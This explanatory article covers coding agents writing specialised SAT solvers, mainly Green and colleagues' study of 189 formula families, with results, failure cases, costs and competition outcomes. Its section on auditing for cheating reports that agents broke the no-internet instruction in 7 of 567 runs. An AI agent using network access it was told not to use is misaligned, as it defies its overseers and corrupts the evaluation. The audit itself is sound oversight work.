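In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let language models edit whole solvers containing tens of thousands of lines of code. Their system, SATLUTION, began with five solvers from the 2024 competition and went through 70 cycles. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes, another made them, and a cluster of 800 computing nodes tested the result on the 2024 problems. Automatic checks removed 11 versions that crashed, 4 that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and 9 that were much slower.

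The best version then solved 347 of the 2025 problems. On the same computers, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334, slightly more than in the official results. This was a good test because SATLUTION's models had not used the 2025 problems for feedback, though only 184 of the 400 problems were new submissions. The models consistently did worse without the rules that people wrote at the start, which covered matters such as programming style and how to check a solver before testing it.

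### A separate solver for each family

All of these systems start from an existing general solver. Green and colleagues instead had a coding agent write a new solver from scratch for each of the 189 families in a public database of 31,809 formulas, and published the results in September 2026. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex tool.

The agent received 80% of a family's formulas, while the other 20% stayed hidden. It had two hours of working time and could test its solver on the formulas it received up to ten times. Its instructions were to work out how the formulas had been encoded, recover the original problem and solve that directly. The solver did not have to work on anything else, and could answer "unknown" if a formula did not fit. Green and colleagues did this once for each of three proof formats, for a total of 567 runs, and used the training results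 to select the best of each family's three solvers.

For comparison, they took whichever of the four competition winners did best on the family's training formulas. Every solver had 600 seconds per formula. On the hidden formulas, the results were:

| | Without proof checking | With proof checking |
|---|---|---|
| Families where the specialist was better | 121 of 189 | 121 of 189 |
| Average improvement in PAR-2 | 12 times | 5 times |
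| Families with an improvement of at least 100 times | 27% | 14% |

The averages are geometric means, so one huge gain can make up for several losses. If one specialist is 100 times better and another is half as good, the geometric mean is √(100 × 0.5), or about 7. Each family also counts equally, whether it has two hidden formulas or several hundred.

A run cost $37 and took an hour and a half on average. Three runs per family therefore cost about $111, although a user who needs only one proof format could pay for a single run. A run typically produced its first working solver after 28 minutes, when it had cost about $11, and that solver was already 1.7 times better than the general solvers on average.

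### Recovering the original problem

About 61% of the specialists could construct a solution or a proof directly from the structure of the problem rather than searching in the usual way. Some 41% recovered a graph from the clauses, and 39% recovered a circuit. Although 58% used clause learning, only 16% relied on it alone.

One family asks whether a number of rooks can stand on a chessboard under certain constraints. From the numbered variables, the specialist recognises the rows of the board and proves that the constraints require more rooks than the rows can hold. The same reasoning settles the problem of eleven packages and ten vans, which is so hard for resolution:

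```
every package is in a van:            packages placed ≥ 11
every van holds at most one package:  packages placed ≤ 10
```

VeriPB, one of the three proof formats, allows a solver to add up inequalities like these, so the proof can be short.

Another family encodes a set of integer equations in a circuit. One specialist solver recovers the equations and, for smaller cases, splits the variables into two halves. It lists the totals each half can produce and looks for a pair that adds up to the required result. With 40 true-or-false variables, it lists two sets of about a million totals instead of trying about a trillion combinations. The specialist solver was 137 times better than the general solvers, although the family had only two hidden formulas.

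The agent found known algorithms that suited each family and implemented them efficiently, rather than inventing new ones. For this, a readable encoding was often more important than a compact one. In a separate test on a version of the pigeonhole problem, the plainest encoding of "at most k of these are true" was one of the worst for the general solvers but led to the fastest specialist solver.

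Solvers specialized for one family of formulas rarely worked on others. About 97% checked whether a formula had the expected structure, and only 27 of the 189 selected solvers attempted formulas from more than half of the other families.

### Where specialists failed

On 68 families, the specialist did no better than the best general solver. It was usually not much worse, but it lost on some large families. One of these, called agile, has 2,597 formulas from circuits. The best general solver solved 499 of the family's 520 hidden formulas, while none of the three specialists solved more than 341.

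The specialist did worst on a family of 11 graph-colouring formulas, where its score was 10,000 times worse than the general solvers'. One formula, which happened to be among the hidden ones, had renamed variables and reordered clauses. The agent had seen no example like it and had not prepared the solver for it. Without this formula, the specialist's score was 14 times better than the general solvers'.

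Proof checking removed some of the gains. In one family of problems, a specialized solver was 917 times better before checking, but its proofs took so long to check that it ended up nearly four times worse than a general solver.

Green and colleagues also tested specialists inside five real systems. They collected formulas from each system, had the agent write a specialist, then gave the system new tasks. A figure above 1 in this table means the specialist was faster than the system's usual solver. Each figure covers only the tasks that both solvers finished.

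| System | Tasks compared | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan (comparing circuits) | 8 of 16 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| ORFS (comparing circuits) | 32 of 32 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| CBMC (checking C programs) | 13 of 15 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Kani (checking Rust programs) | 3 of 7 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Conda (choosing software packages), newer solver | 2 of 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The specialized solvers helped with circuits, although the one for OpenTitan could not handle half of the new tasks. Elsewhere they were slower. CBMC and Kani normally keep a solver running and add clauses as they go, which the specialized solvers could not do. Conda's newer solver works directly on packages instead of translating them into clauses, so it already has the high-level structure that a specialized solver must reconstruct.

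### How many problems make it worthwhile

A specialized solver saves time overall only if it is used enough to make up for the time spent writing it. Suppose the general solver needs 10 seconds per formula, the specialized solver needs 2, and writing the specialized solver takes 5,400 seconds. The specialized solver saves 8 seconds per formula, so it has to solve 5,400 / 8 = 675 formulas before the user gains any time.

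Green and colleagues simulated the choice between running existing solvers and writing a specialist solver for one family of formulas, on machines with 1 to 64 processor cores. With few formulas, it was usually best to run one existing solver, or all four at once if there were spare cores. Above about 2,000 formulas, writing a specialist was best for most families on every size of machine. Users who expect the same kind of formula for years can write a specialist before they reach that number, because they only have to write it once.

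### The audit for cheating

The agents could have cheated by downloading the hidden formulas or packaging an existing solver as their own. Green and colleagues switched off the web search tool and told the agents not to use the internet, but did not cut off the network. Afterwards, they had language models read every transcript and all the solvers' code, and used a script to search the agents' commands for signs of network access. People reviewed every run the models judged to be cheating and spot-checked others.

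The audit found violations in 7 of the 567 runs. The researchers discarded and repeated these runs, and a second audit found no violations in the new ones. They could have prevented the network violations by isolating the machines completely. They had left the network on so that agents could install software, but no agent tried to.

A typical specialist scored almost the same on the hidden formulas as on the training formulas, so the specialists did not simply memorise the training formulas. This comparison cannot show how much GPT-5.6 Sol already knew about these families, since its training data probably included many papers on them.

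### The 2026 competition

Before publishing the study, Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred early specialists into one general solver and entered it in the 2026 SAT Competition. It won the SAT track, the part of the main competition that ranks solvers on satisfiable formulas, but Satsuma-iter with Kissat won overall.

A combination like this has the same purpose as SATzilla, but it can choose a solver differently, by trying specialized solvers in turn. Most of them reject an unsuitable formula within a second, so a program could try a hundred of them on a formula in under two minutes of the 5,000 seconds allowed.

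More computing power also helped general solvers, but not by much. SAtRes reports that its parallel solver, Mallob, solved 300 formulas with 32 cores and a 1,000-second limit. The overall winner of the main track solved 276 with one core and a 5,000-second limit. With 800 cores and a 200-second limit, Mallob solved 301.

### Is a general engine still needed?

One interpretation of the specialized solvers' success is that general engines were a compromise. A good solver took experts years to write, so they wrote one and used it for everything, and a technique that helped with only one family of problems was hardly worth maintaining. That reason for generality disappears if a specialized solver costs $37. The specialized solvers use known algorithms, which supports this view, because people could have written many of them earlier if anyone had paid for the work.

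Saving programming work was only one reason for general engines. An agent needs sample formulas to fit a solver to a workload, and the user needs enough similar problems to make up for the time this takes. Someone with a single unfamiliar formula has neither. General solvers also remained better on more than a third of the formula families, even after the agent had studied examples.

Another interpretation is that the generality has moved from the solver to the agent, which writes the specialists. Green and colleagues used the same agent and main instructions for every family, changing only the family's name and the sample formulas. In the delivery task, a specialist might recognise the towns and packages in the clauses and write out the plan without searching. It might still work if the user changed the destination, but if the user added fuel, it would probably return "unknown", and the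 agent would have to write another specialist.

This interpretation fits the results better, but the agent had help. The researchers suggested methods such as matching, Gaussian elimination and symmetry reduction in its instructions, which they revised after early agents kept writing general solvers. The family names, such as "fpga-routing", also gave the agent information that an ordinary SAT solver could not use.

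The common format and the checkers are as important as before. Because all 189 families use the same kind of file, one set of instructions and one testing service could handle them all. The 567 selected specialist solvers contain nearly 500,000 lines of code that nobody has fully read, and users can rely on them only because a separate program checks each answer. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page requires a certificate for every answer in the main track, whether a human or a machine wrote the solver.

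The checkers found one real error in the study. The specialist for "fpga-routing" sometimes dropped a minus sign when reading a very long line, which turned "not x" into "x". It then solved the wrong formula, and the checker rejected its answer.
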